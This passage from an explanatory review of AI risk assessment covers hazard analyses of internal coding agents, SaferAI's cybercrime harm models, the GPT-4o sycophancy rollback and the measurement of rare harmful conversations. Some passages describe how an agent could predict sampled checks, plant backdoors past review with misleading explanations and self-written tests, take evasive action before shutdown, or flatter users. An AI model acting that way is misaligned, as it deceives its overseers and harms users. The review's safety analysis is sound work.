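- H-2: its output enters the company's systems without effective independent checks.
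- H-3: only automated tools filter critical monitoring data before it reaches a person.
- H-4: the safeguards do not match the model's actual abilities or autonomy.
- H-5: the AI receives a task beyond what the company has validated it for.
- H-6: the AI works faster than its overseers can detect a problem and step in.
- H-7: the AI influences the tests, monitors or training data that the company uses to judge it.
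- H-8: other systems depend on the AI in ways that prevent a safe shutdown or rollback.

The analyst then turns each hazard into constraints. For H-4, the company must keep its safeguards at or above the level the model's abilities require. If they fall below that level, the company must detect this and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model. If losses have already occurred, the company must halt the model, audit its actions, repair the harm and validate the safeguards before restarting it.

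The next step is to map who controls what. In this model, a safety and security team oversees the engineers and the agent, an engineer directs the agent, and the agent changes the codebase. The safety team can stop the agent or replace its output with that of a trusted model. The engineer can stop the agent, instruct it or change its permissions. The agent can write code and run commands.

For each of these actions, the analyst considers four ways it could be unsafe: someone fails to take it, takes it when doing so causes harm, takes it at the wrong time, or continues it for too long or stops it too soon. This yielded 22 unsafe control actions. In one, which Carlucci and colleagues trace to H-4, the safety team stops the agent only after it has produced harmful output.

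To explain how that could happen, it helps to break the delay into parts. A stop command works only if:

time to detect + time to decide + time to carry out < time until the harm is done

Suppose the agent starts changing settings on the company's servers, and after 40 minutes nobody can undo the damage. A member of the safety team normally sees an alert after 30 minutes and can stop the agent within a minute. Four of the study's loss scenarios describe how this could fail (the numbers here are invented):

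| Loss scenario | What happens in the example |
| --- | --- |
| Slow procedure | The team member sees the problem but needs two managers' approval, which takes another 15 minutes |
| Delayed feedback | The alert waits in a queue for an extra 20 minutes |
| Too much noise | The alert arrives on time among 200 others, and nobody opens it for an hour |
| Harm already spreading | The command arrives after 31 minutes, but an automated process copied the agent's changes to other systems after five |

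In all four cases, the monitor detects the problem and the stop command works. A company that tested the monitor and the stop command separately could conclude that it was safe.

The connection with H-4 becomes clearer if the company replaces its agent with one that can work for longer. Carlucci and colleagues describe the monitoring at Anthropic and OpenAI as happening after a session ends. If a session lasts ten minutes and review takes another 30, a person sees a harmful first step within 40 minutes. If a session lasts eight hours, the person might not see that step for eight and a half hours, so the safeguards are much weaker even though the company hasn't changed them. In the study's composite description, automatic filters also block risky actions during the most autonomous sessions, but the company has not evaluated those filters against the risk pathways it has defined.

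STPA also needs a capability test here. The analyst can establish that safeguards must match the model's abilities, but only testing can show how long the model can work without help, how quickly it acts and whether it can evade the monitor. Without those results, the company can't tell whether its safeguards meet this constraint.

Carlucci and colleagues used a large language model to draft about 250 specific scenarios for the 22 unsafe control actions, then checked them. A separate instance of the model grouped the scenarios into 35 general types. In some types, a command has no effect because, for example, an old login token still works after the engineer withdraws a permission, or the agent stops but leaves other programs running. In another, staff become less willing to issue or obey a stop command after a false alarm.

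It is harder to say whether older methods would have missed these scenarios. In *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) claim that in every comparison, STPA found all the causes that traditional methods found and many more, at lower cost. But they developed and promote STPA, and the evidence they cite is presentations at workshops on the method. Carlucci and colleagues did not do a fault-tree analysis for comparison. STPA does at least require the analyst to consider timing for every command.

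### FRAM: controls that weaken through ordinary use

FRAM, which Erik Hollnagel set out in a 2012 book, starts from normal work. The analyst divides the work into activities and records what each needs, what it produces and what regulates it. The analyst then considers what would happen if several activities varied at once, each within its acceptable range.

Carlucci and colleagues modelled four activities: a developer assigns a task and submits the result, the agent writes and runs code, reviewers and automated tests decide whether to accept it, and the monitoring team watches the agent. Two background activities provide the infrastructure and set the policies. FRAM normally treats machines as predictable, but they had to drop that assumption because the agent works at machine speed with output that varies as much as a person's.

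Most of this variation comes together at review. The reviewer receives the developer's submission, the agent's code and explanation, the company's review rules and, in principle, a risk score from the monitor. Because monitoring happens after the session, the score may arrive after the code is in the codebase. Carlucci and colleagues derived four patterns from these connections.

Several controls can weaken together because staff are under pressure to work faster and deal with fewer false alarms. They add exceptions to permissions, remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and keep the same review requirements while the number of changes grows. Each decision makes sense on its own, but the small losses multiply. If three independent checks each catch 90% of harmful changes, one in 1,000 gets past all three. If each check catches only 80%, eight in 1,000 do. A manager looking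 at one check might not see a reason to act, because no single check has become dramatically worse.

When the company installs a new model, by contrast, the safeguards can immediately become inadequate. The monitoring team set its thresholds using the old model's behaviour, and the new one may make different mistakes or hide them better. The risk is greatest if employees get access before testing is complete, which the senior safety officer can authorise. A rule barring use of a new model until the company has tested the monitors against it would address this risk.

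Agent-written code can also become the standard by which people judge the agent. The agent reads the codebase for context, adds to it and reads its own additions during the next task. Suppose it habitually omits a check that keeps customers' records separate. After several months, much of the surrounding code lacks the check too, and the agent has written tests that don't cover it. A reviewer who compares a new change with the existing code finds nothing unusual. This can gradually lead to H-7, in which the AI influences the means of judging it, even if the agent doesn't intend it.

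The remaining pattern concerns the explanation that accompanies the agent's code. If the explanation describes a check as redundant, the reviewer may confirm that the agent removed it cleanly but not ask whether it was redundant. Carlucci and colleagues argue that this can affect even a careful reviewer with plenty of time. So hiring more reviewers would not solve the problem. A company could find out how serious it is by showing some reviewers only the code and comparing what they catch with what reviewers who also see the explanation catch.

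Carlucci and colleagues also discarded two patterns. One involved information leaking as a side effect of the agent's work, which was unrealistic given the assumed safeguards. The other involved the control software decaying, which turned out to be an ordinary maintenance problem. Discarding them gives some reassurance that the method doesn't treat every imaginable problem as a risk of losing control.

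The three methods' findings fit together. STECA showed that companies name no one to keep the rules behind their controls up to date, and the drift pattern describes what could happen without such a person. STPA identified late intervention as a danger, and FRAM identified monitoring after the session as one source of that delay. Carlucci and colleagues recommend using STECA, then STPA, then FRAM, but they ran all three in parallel and have not tested that order.

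### Measuring whether controls still work

An outsider can learn from a safety framework that a company has human review, but not whether reviewers still find problems after a year of rising workloads. Carlucci and colleagues therefore propose that companies regularly report operational measures. The first three rows below come from their proposals, and the last two are additions for patterns that their list does not measure directly.

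| Possible weakness | What to measure |
| --- | --- |
| Controls drift together | The share of agent activity under monitoring; the number and age of exceptions to permissions and sandbox rules |
| Intervention comes too late | The time between an alert and an intervention |
| Review becomes superficial | The volume of agent-written changes relative to reviewers' capacity; the quality of a sample of reviews |
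| A new model outruns its monitors | The time between employees getting access to the model and the company testing its monitors against it |
| Agent-written code becomes the standard | The share of tests and documentation that the agent wrote |

Some of these numbers are easy to misread. Fewer alerts could mean that the agent is behaving better or that the monitor is catching less. Checking the quality of a sample of reviews and planting known flaws both help show which is happening.

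Publishing everything would also help attackers, who could use a list of sandbox exceptions or learn how long they have before anyone responds. Carlucci and colleagues suggest giving the public aggregated or redacted figures and giving the full data in confidence to a designated auditor, such as a national AI safety institute. They note that current regulation does not generally require companies to disclose this kind of information.

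### A checklist of causes specific to AI

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study, used STPA differently, to build a general table of causes that analysts can use as prompts for their own systems. STAMP, the theory behind STPA, explains accidents as failures to keep a system within safe limits. Sean Fillingham worked on both studies, so their agreement is not fully independent.

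Barrett and colleagues considered a simple loop in which people oversee a process that includes an AI system, act on it and get information back. For each part of the loop, they asked which properties of AI could cause a loss of control. Some of the answers resemble the findings of Carlucci and colleagues. People may be too slow for the AI, rely on it too much to switch it off, or relax the rules because nothing has gone wrong yet. Barrett and colleagues recommend regular audits and careful management of changes to catch such decline early, and they treat their absence as a warning sign.

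Other causes in the table involve an AI system with goals of its own. It may behave well during tests because it recognises them, conceal abilities, or obey instructions only when they suit its goals. In a worked example, an intelligence agency uses an AI agent to read suspects' messages and flag bomb plots, while staff check samples of its work. If the agent can predict which conversations the staff will sample, it can behave well on those and ignore its instructions on the rest. The staff would see good results and have no reason to intervene.

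In the same example, an agent disobeys for a good reason. Staff tell it to flag every use of a certain word, but it doesn't comply because it recognises that this would swamp analysts with false alarms. The staff notice only the disobedience and force it to follow the instruction, which makes them more likely to miss a real plot. Control can therefore fail because the people in charge misunderstand the situation, even when the agent has the right aim.

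Barrett and colleagues start from the properties of AI, whereas Carlucci and colleagues start from a company's roles and procedures. The table brings more of a threat model into the analysis, but it cannot show which company rule or team would let a particular cause lead to harm. It covers only the operation of one simple loop and leaves out human saboteurs, layers of management and regulation, and interactions among AI agents. Barrett and colleagues do not claim that it is complete. They also leave open whether their framework could apply to AI far more capable than people. They suggest that if such a system were uncontrollable, trying to model its controls could at least help designers recognise that they should not build it.

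### Limits of the analysis

The 2026 study identifies problems that could arise in a plausible company, without establishing whether they occur in real ones. FRAM depends on watching how people actually work, but Carlucci and colleagues had only descriptions of how companies intend the work to happen. They derived their four patterns from the connections between activities and have no data on how often the patterns occur or how much damage they do.

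Different analysts could also reach different results from the same documents. For example, Carlucci and colleagues link the late stop command to H-4 and, in their full table, to excessive permissions and unchecked output. They do not link it to H-6, in which the AI works faster than its overseers can respond, although that seems the most obvious match. An analyst who made that link might concentrate on slowing the agent down instead of strengthening the safeguards. Carlucci and colleagues accept such variation as normal in these methods, which make judgements open to inspection but do not eliminate them.

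They also used language models to interpret documents, draft and group scenarios, and suggest connections and patterns. They reviewed the output but acknowledge that using the models could have skewed which possibilities they considered, so the results are a list of candidate hazards. They chose not to rank the hazards because estimating likelihood and severity would require incident histories and operational data that companies don't publish. A company with limited staff would have to rank them itself before using the list to decide what to fix first.

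The most important limit when the model is misaligned is FRAM's assumption that everyone is trying to do the job properly under imperfect conditions. STPA does not assume this, and the study's scenarios include false feedback and an agent that takes evasive action just before shutdown. But the four FRAM patterns describe variation that affects the controls only by accident, as when a tired reviewer happens to get a badly flawed change.

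An agent working against its controls could submit a backdoor when the review queue is longest, write an explanation that directs attention elsewhere and add tests that the backdoor will pass. *Engineering a Safer World*, a 2026 essay by a former risk modeller at the UK's AI Security Institute, extends this concern beyond the company. It argues that AI systems can act on any level of the hierarchy that is supposed to control them, including monitoring, research, regulation and public debate, so the problem may become one of security against an adversary. The essay also points out that automating research leaves fewer employees who could notice a problem and report it.

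The company's ordinary records would then be misleading, because they mostly reflect accidental flaws. Checking a fixed sample of the agent's work might detect gradual drift, but an agent that could predict the sample would misbehave only outside it. The company needs a threat model that specifies what the agent might want, what it knows about the controls and how well it can deceive people. Capability tests can show how realistic those assumptions are.

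According to the study's composite description, companies already run exercises in which they tell an agent to sabotage a code change and check whether the monitor catches it. The FRAM patterns suggest making these exercises harder by running them the day after a model upgrade, with a full review queue, a persuasive explanation and tests that the agent wrote itself.

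## A quantitative model of AI-assisted cybercrime

There is more data on cybercrime than on the internal agents that Carlucci and colleagues studied. Police forces, government agencies and security firms publish figures on attacks, ransoms and losses. In December 2025, SaferAI used such figures to build nine risk models of AI-assisted cyberattacks. Each converts an AI model's scores on hacking tests into an estimate of yearly damage in dollars.

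Capability thresholds are not tied to harm. *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, SaferAI's account of the project, points out that a company that never estimates the harm can't tell whether its safeguards have reduced it enough. The risk models therefore combine measurements of capability with information about criminals, their victims and the money they extract.

### From attacks to dollars

Each risk model multiplies four factors:

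Expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

Suppose that, without AI, criminals make 1,000 attempts a year against a certain kind of company, 5% of them succeed, and each success costs the victim $200,000. The expected harm is $10 million a year. (These numbers are invented.) If AI raises the number of attempts by 20%, the probability of success by 20% and the damage by 10%, the total becomes:

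1,200 × 6% × $220,000 = $15.84 million

Harm has grown by 58%, although no factor grew by more than 20%. A hacking test mostly helps estimate the probability of success. The number of attempts also depends on how many criminals want to try, and the damage depends on how much a victim can afford to pay.

To estimate the probability of success, SaferAI divided attacks into stages from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that groups attackers' methods under 14 objectives. The stages include initial access to a network, privilege escalation (gaining an administrator's powers), lateral movement (spreading to other machines) and impact (the damage itself). An attacker has to succeed at every stage, so the probabilities multiply, as they do under an AND gate in a fault tree. The 5% in the example could come from four stages:

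0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05

If AI raised only the second probability, from 40% to 48%, the whole attack would succeed 6% of the time. Each probability is conditional on the previous stage, so the stages don't have to be independent. But the calculation treats every stage as either a success or a failure, so it omits cases where an attacker gets in but leaves traces that help the defenders later.

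### Nine scenarios and a world without AI

SaferAI chose scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and method. It kept combinations that are common or realistic and that it expected AI to affect.

| Attacker | Scenario |
| --- | --- |
| Amateur | Deceptive emails and invoice fraud |
| One to three criminals | Stealing data and threatening to publish it |
| One to three criminals | Stealing passwords to sell to other criminals |
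| Syndicate of about ten | Forcing a company's online services offline |
| Syndicate of about ten | Ransomware against a small company |
| Syndicate of about ten | Ransomware against a large company |
| Leading cyber-capable institution | Sabotage of a regional power utility |
| Leading cyber-capable institution | Sabotage of a large, multi-state power utility |
| Top unit of a leading state | Espionage against a weapons manufacturer |

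For each scenario, SaferAI estimated a baseline, meaning the harm attackers would cause without useful help from AI. It relied mostly on figures from before criminals widely adopted AI. A cybersecurity expert reviewed each risk model.

The baseline is itself uncertain. Attackers seldom publicise their failures and victims often don't disclose attacks, so there is little public data on how often each stage succeeds. SaferAI also found that different sources gave widely different values for the same statistic.

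### Turning test scores into probabilities

The next step is to link each factor to a risk indicator. SaferAI considered more than twenty cybersecurity benchmarks and kept two. It rejected the others, often because they used multiple-choice questions or relied on a language model to mark the answers. Cybench consists of 40 "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. BountyBench uses real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards.

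Nobody has data showing how much a given score changes a criminal's chance of success, so SaferAI asked experts to estimate it. It had first tried this on a single stage in March 2025. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a crime group that has deceived its way into a large company's systems and now has to create and install malware. Professional forecasters had put the group's chance of success without AI at 25%. For each of five Cybench puzzles, the experts estimated the group's chance of success with an AI model that could solve that puzzle but nothing harder. The fastest human teams had taken from 7 minutes to five and a half hours to solve these puzzles.

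Eleven of the twenty invited experts accepted. Only seven answered for every puzzle, and Murray and colleagues discarded responses from two experts who had misread the question. The workshop lasted two hours, with 15 minutes for each puzzle. Participants made a private estimate, discussed it in one of two groups and then revised it. They thought the AI models of the time would raise the chance of success from 25% to between 30% and 35%, and that a model that could solve the hardest puzzles would raise it to between 40% and 65%.

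Much of that second range came from disagreement between the two groups. On the fourth puzzle, three experts in one group settled on 55% to 60%, while both final estimates recorded for the other group were 33%. The more worried group thought that many criminals have weak technical skills and would gain a lot from such a model. The sceptics replied that real attacks are messier than the puzzles. More testing on the same puzzles would not settle this, because the groups disagreed about what can be inferred from them. Murray and colleagues recommend tests closer to the real task, including uplift trials. Some participants also felt pressure to raise their estimate with each puzzle because they saw the puzzles in order of difficulty.

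For the December models, SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They worked on one scenario, ransomware against a small company. With ten factors and five test tasks for each, an expert could face 50 questions. For each question, the expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between them. The experts then discussed their answers and revised them. *Quantitative AI risk assessment* reports that this one scenario cost $10,000 and took eight weeks.

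In the discussion, experts raised factors in crime that no hacking test measures. Some argued that the main obstacle to joining a ransomware operation is getting accepted, not technical skill. One gang, LockBit, asked newcomers for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others thought that gangs might avoid launching many more attacks for fear of attracting attention, or that ransom payments depend mainly on the victim's policy. Such factors could limit the harm no matter how well an AI model hacks.

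SaferAI lacked the resources to repeat the process for the other eight scenarios, so it had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. One human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

SaferAI also discards detail from the test scores before using them. It represents an AI model by the hardest task the model can solve and assumes that the model can solve everything easier. On BountyBench, the best system SaferAI knew of in late 2025 had solved five of 47 tasks, which ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty. SaferAI added these ranks to get 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and including the 15th would exceed 113, so SaferAI treated the system as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder. The system had actually solved two of those 14 and three harder ones. SaferAI acknowledges that the procedure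 is imperfect.

### Joining the estimates

SaferAI combines the estimates in a Bayesian network. This is a diagram of uncertain quantities in which arrows show which quantities depend directly on which others, and the arrows never form a loop. Each quantity has a probability distribution that depends on the values of the quantities pointing to it. Suppose a developer is 70% sure that its new AI model can solve a certain hard task. Experts think an attack would succeed 6% of the time if it can and 5% if it can't. The network combines the two cases:

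0.7 × 6% + 0.3 × 5% = 5.7%

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), SaferAI's description of the general method, chooses such networks because they are as easy to read as a tree, let one pathway depend on another, and combine data with expert judgement. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes using these networks to set thresholds for cyber risk.

SaferAI's networks use only some of these abilities. They calculate the overall chance that an attack succeeds, but can't calculate how success at one stage changes the chance of success at another.

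To turn the network into a range of possible harms, a computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's range, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times. Drawing every value in a round from the same expert preserves that expert's general pessimism, if any. Otherwise, the calculation treats the number of attacks and the damage from each as independent.

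Assuming that the number of attacks and the damage per attack are independent can substantially understate expected harm. Suppose AI is equally likely to leave the number of attacks unchanged or triple it, and the same is true of the damage per attack. Each then doubles on average. If the two are independent, expected harm is 2 × 2, or four times the baseline. If they always rise together, because profitable attacks attract more criminals, expected harm is the average of one and nine, or five times the baseline.

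### What the risk models found

SaferAI compared three levels of AI: none, the best available in late 2025, and a hypothetical system at the top of both benchmarks. With late-2025 AI, expected harm rose in seven of the nine scenarios. The largest increase was for amateurs who commit invoice fraud through deceptive emails. But neither benchmark tests deception. The increase comes from the language model's judgement that AI helps criminals research their victims and write personal messages. That judgement is plausible, but it depends little on the hacking scores.

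Expected harm fell for espionage and for ransomware against large companies. The language model's explanation was that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But part of the fall came from how it handled uncertainty. For example, a baseline with a 95% chance of $10 million in harm and a 5% chance of $1 billion has an average of $59.5 million. If an estimator doubles the likely figure to $20 million but omits the rare disaster, the average falls to $20 million. The language model's estimates contained a milder version of this mistake because they replaced wide, lopsided ranges with narrow, symmetrical ones.

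No single factor contributed most in every scenario. SaferAI divided the change in harm among the factors using Shapley values, a method for sharing a total among its contributors. When factors are only multiplied together, each factor's share is proportional to the logarithm of its increase. In the invented example, attempts and the probability of success would each account for about 40% of the increase, and damage for the remaining 20%. In SaferAI's results, the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. In the language model's estimates, the risk of arrest and a lack of infrastructure would hold attackers back.

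In the ransomware scenario that the human experts assessed, AI changed which stage was hardest for the attacker. Privilege escalation was a bigger obstacle than lateral movement without AI, but a smaller one with late-2025 AI, because the experts expected AI to help much more with privilege escalation. A small company could use this result to decide where to strengthen its defences. The estimated harm also depended more on BountyBench scores than on Cybench scores, perhaps because BountyBench is harder and more realistic.

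Uncertainty grew with capability in almost every scenario, and no single factor explained most of it. In the human estimates, the average harm was above the 75th percentile of the results. A small number of very bad outcomes therefore accounted for much of the average, and the median alone would not show them. SaferAI acknowledges that its questions were not designed to measure this tail risk and suggests modelling it separately.

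### How human and AI estimates differed

For the ransomware scenario, SaferAI could compare the language model's estimates with human ones. The model's probabilities differed from the human ones by 6% on average and never by more than 15%. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, were often lower than the human ones, by as much as 70%.

These gaps also multiply, so if all three quantities were 70% lower, the total would be 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or less than 3% of the human figure. The actual estimates of how much AI would increase total harm differed by more than a factor of ten in some cases. SaferAI concludes that its other eight scenarios may understate the harm, although nobody yet knows which estimates are more accurate.

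The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the humans did. This could reflect real agreement, but five experts simulated by one language model probably share many of its assumptions. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* calls the AI estimator internally consistent, based on a comparison of two benchmarks that test similar abilities. In the cyber models, however, the estimator sometimes predicted less help from an AI model that could solve a harder task, even though the instructions said this model could also solve all the easier ones. This may be because the estimator judged how relevant each task was to the attack and overlooked the rest of the instructions.

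### After the benchmarks

SaferAI wanted benchmarks on which AI models could still improve, so that the risk models would also cover future AI. In its late-2025 calculations, the best scores were 55% on a version of Cybench that left out a few tasks and 12.5% on BountyBench, but AI models improved faster than the benchmarks did.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reports that two 2026 models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, scored close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks first used to compare them. Anthropic said that when Mythos Preview came out, no public test of writing exploits, programs that take advantage of a software flaw, was hard enough to measure it. Researchers then produced two harder tests, ExploitBench and ExploitGym. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* describes how both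 models also reached the limit of the UK AI Security Institute's cyber tests. None of these sources gives a score on Cybench or BountyBench, but it is reasonable to infer that 2026 models have reached the top of SaferAI's scale.

Once an AI model reaches the top of the benchmarks, the estimated harm stops rising, so a much stronger successor would receive the same estimate. Replacing the benchmarks would help, but would require asking the experts about every factor again. More broadly, Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reports that fixed tests of isolated tasks no longer capture how advanced models behave in realistic settings. In the discussion below *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, SaferAI says its reliance on two benchmarks is probably the method's main limitation. It is working on adding simulated networks, transcripts of what AI models do during tests,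 and records of real incidents.

The risk models also assume that defences stay the same. In *A Mythos moment*, a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues (2026) point out that advanced AI strengthens defence as well as attack, though the costs may favour attackers. In the invented example, if better defences cut the success rate from 6% to 4%, yearly harm would be $10.56 million, barely above the level without AI.

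SaferAI further assumes that every attacker can use everything the AI model can do, because determined users have often managed to get around safeguards. This makes the results unsuitable for judging the safeguards. SaferAI suggests adding a factor for the chance that an attacker gets full access. If only 30% of the attacks in the example benefited from AI, the expected harm would be about $11.75 million:

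0.7 × $10 million + 0.3 × $15.84 million = $11.75 million

A company would need to test its refusals, monitoring and account checks to find out whether 30% was realistic. With this extra factor, the risk model could estimate how much harm a particular safeguard prevents, which a capability score can't do.

### False precision

A figure such as $15.84 million looks like a measurement even when it is based on guesses by nine people or a language model. SaferAI has not checked its results against real incidents and warns against basing decisions directly on them without further validation.

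A commenter on *Quantitative AI risk assessment* objected to the method, arguing that experts would give better estimates if someone described the AI model to them and asked directly about the total damage. They could then consider things the formula leaves out, such as criminals rushing into a profitable kind of attack or governments stepping in. The commenter added that if experts agree on the small questions but disagree about the total, they disagree about how the parts fit together, and a formula chosen by the organisers hides that disagreement.

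SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that each expert might imagine a different scenario when asked a broad one. It also wants to know which factors cause the harm, which a single total would not show. But it admitted that errors in combining the narrow answers might cancel out the benefit, and it hopes to use both approaches and compare the results. That would be a useful test, although the two sets of estimates could agree and still be wrong.

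The broader argument for using numbers is that people make these estimates anyway. A company that releases an AI model because it provides no "meaningful" help to criminals has made a judgement about likelihood and damage without writing it down. SaferAI cites the 1975 study of American reactors as a precedent. The study's figures drew heavy criticism, and the US nuclear regulator partly rejected its findings in 1979, but its assumptions were in writing, so critics could challenge them one by one. The Three Mile Island accident later confirmed the study's finding that seemingly minor events contributed more to the danger than the dramatic failures that had worried regulators.

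This is a good argument for writing the estimates down, but it doesn't make the totals accurate. SaferAI suggests using its figures mainly for comparisons, such as deciding which risks to address first. Comparisons need care too, because the fall in expected harm from espionage was a comparison and came partly from a mistake about ranges.

The width of the range matters most when a company or regulator sets a risk tolerance, the level of harm it will accept. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* argues that thresholds should be quantitative despite the uncertainty, so that people know when they are approaching one. Suppose the limit is $12 million a year. If the range is trustworthy, an estimate of $15 million to $60 million shows that the harm exceeds the limit. With an estimate of $8 million to $60 million, it might not, and a company that reported only the middle of the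 range would conceal that uncertainty.

### Why the method does not yet extend to loss of control

SaferAI is now applying the method to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also plans to cover loss of control, but describes that work as very different and more qualitative. Loss of control is hard to quantify for the same reasons that led Carlucci and colleagues not to estimate probabilities, and each reason means a model would lack something the cyber models depend on.

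The cyber models can multiply probabilities because analysts have studied enough attacks to agree on the main stages, but there is no such agreement for loss of control. An agent might copy itself to outside computers or gain permissions through a series of reasonable requests. If it can skip a stage or take another route, multiplying the probabilities along one route will understate the danger.

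There are also no past loss-of-control catastrophes to count, and Murray and colleagues describe loss of control as unprecedented by definition. Its probability in a world without AI is zero, so the increase from a new AI model can't be expressed as a percentage. The experts would have to estimate the whole probability instead.

The most difficult gap is intent. In the cyber models, a human criminal has already decided to attack, so the analyst only has to estimate how much the AI helps. For a misaligned agent, the analyst also has to estimate how often it would try to cause harm, and tests of what AI models tend to do are immature. Suppose an agent takes a million actions a year, and the chance that any one of them is a serious attempt to escape control is between one in a million and one in a billion. The agent would then make, on average, between one attempt a year and one every thousand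 years, and scores on hacking tests cannot narrow that range.

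## Evidence from use after release

Many of the numbers SaferAI asked experts to estimate were frequencies, such as how many attacks criminals attempt in a year. A company with a popular chatbot can measure some frequencies directly, because it has records of what people ask and how the model replies. These records can also reveal harms that nobody thought to test for before release.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

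In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, OpenAI scores them with a set of reward signals, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how the model used memory, and included fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the ratings probably increased sycophancy, because users sometimes prefer agreeable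 answers.

The update went through several checks before release:

| Check | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Automated tests of skills, personality and usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety tests, mostly for harm by malicious users | No test tracked sycophancy |
| Hands-on testing by experienced staff | Some felt that the model was slightly off, but nobody explicitly named sycophancy |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like it |

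OpenAI had researchers working on emotional reliance, but its release checks did not yet include their work. The company weighed favorable measurements against a few testers' unease and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call". A capability threshold would not have helped, because a model can agree with people too much without gaining any new dangerous ability.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage data and user feedback that the model was misbehaving. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Users therefore had the unmodified update for about three days, at a time when ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

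Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes the updated model as endorsing harmful statements. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts an example from Bloomberg in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating hunger, which it wrote.

OpenAI first drew the wrong conclusion from evidence from use, then corrected it using later evidence of the same kind. The trial measured whether people liked the responses, but their appeal was part of the problem, so a larger trial would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion.

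OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release checks. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight, to let some volunteers try certain updates early, and to block launches over problems such as deception or personality even when user trials look good. It acknowledged that people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had not been a primary focus of its safety work.

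### Estimating how many users are in distress

Six months later, OpenAI estimated how common some of these personal conversations were. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives these shares:

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (including suicidal thoughts) |
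| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

To produce these estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what counts as a sign in each category, had outside clinicians review its definitions, and measured recent traffic. It warned that the estimates could change materially because such conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement have a large effect. The categories also overlap, so adding the shares would count some people twice.

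NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) applies the 0.15% share from 2025 to a later count of 900 million users and estimates that more than 1.35 million people a week show signs of suicidal planning or intent. The two figures are from different dates, but the estimate gives a reasonable idea of the scale.

The estimates describe distress among users, not harm that ChatGPT caused. Many of these people would have been in distress anyway, and some may have found the chatbot helpful. Measuring its effect would require a comparison with similar people who didn't use it. But with this many users in distress, even a low failure rate would affect many people. If the model responded badly to 1% of those 1.35 million people, that would be 13,500 people a week.

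OpenAI also estimated that an October update to GPT-5, which had replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model, cut the rate of inadequate responses in real traffic by 65% for the first two categories and by about 80% for emotional reliance. Pre-release tests showed a larger improvement. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that acceptable responses rose from 27% with the August version of GPT-5 to 93% with the October version in difficult mental-health conversations, and from 51% to 98% in those about emotional reliance.

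OpenAI had launched the August version three months after promising to take such behaviour more seriously, and before these tests existed. The 27% probably makes that version look worse than it was, because OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. A new model would tend to do better on cases chosen because the old one had failed. The estimated 65% fall in real traffic is a better guide to what users experienced, although OpenAI is the only source for it. By November, OpenAI had made both tests part of its safety review for GPT-5.1.

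### Looking for one conversation in 10,000

The difficulty of measuring rare conversations is mostly arithmetical. Suppose 1 conversation in 10,000 is harmful. A classifier, meaning a program that sorts conversations into categories, catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In a million conversations, it would produce:

| | Harmful | Harmless |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All conversations | 100 | 999,900 |
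| Flagged | 90 | 9,999 |

Share of flags that are right = 90 / (90 + 9,999) ≈ 0.9%

More than 99% of the flags are false alarms. A reviewer who spent two minutes on each would work for about 336 hours to find 90 harmful conversations. A second, independent classifier with the same error rates would raise the share of correct flags to about 45%, but the pair would miss 19 of the 100 harmful conversations instead of 10. The improvement would be smaller if both classifiers wrongly flagged the same kind of fiction.

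False alarms distort estimates of frequency too. The classifier flags about 1% of conversations, a hundred times the true share of harmful ones. A company can correct for this if it knows the classifier's error rates:

Estimated share = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

With the right rates, the company gets 0.01%. But if it thinks the false-alarm rate is 0.9% when it is 1%, it gets about 0.12%, twelve times the true figure. If it thinks the rate is 1.1%, it gets a negative number.

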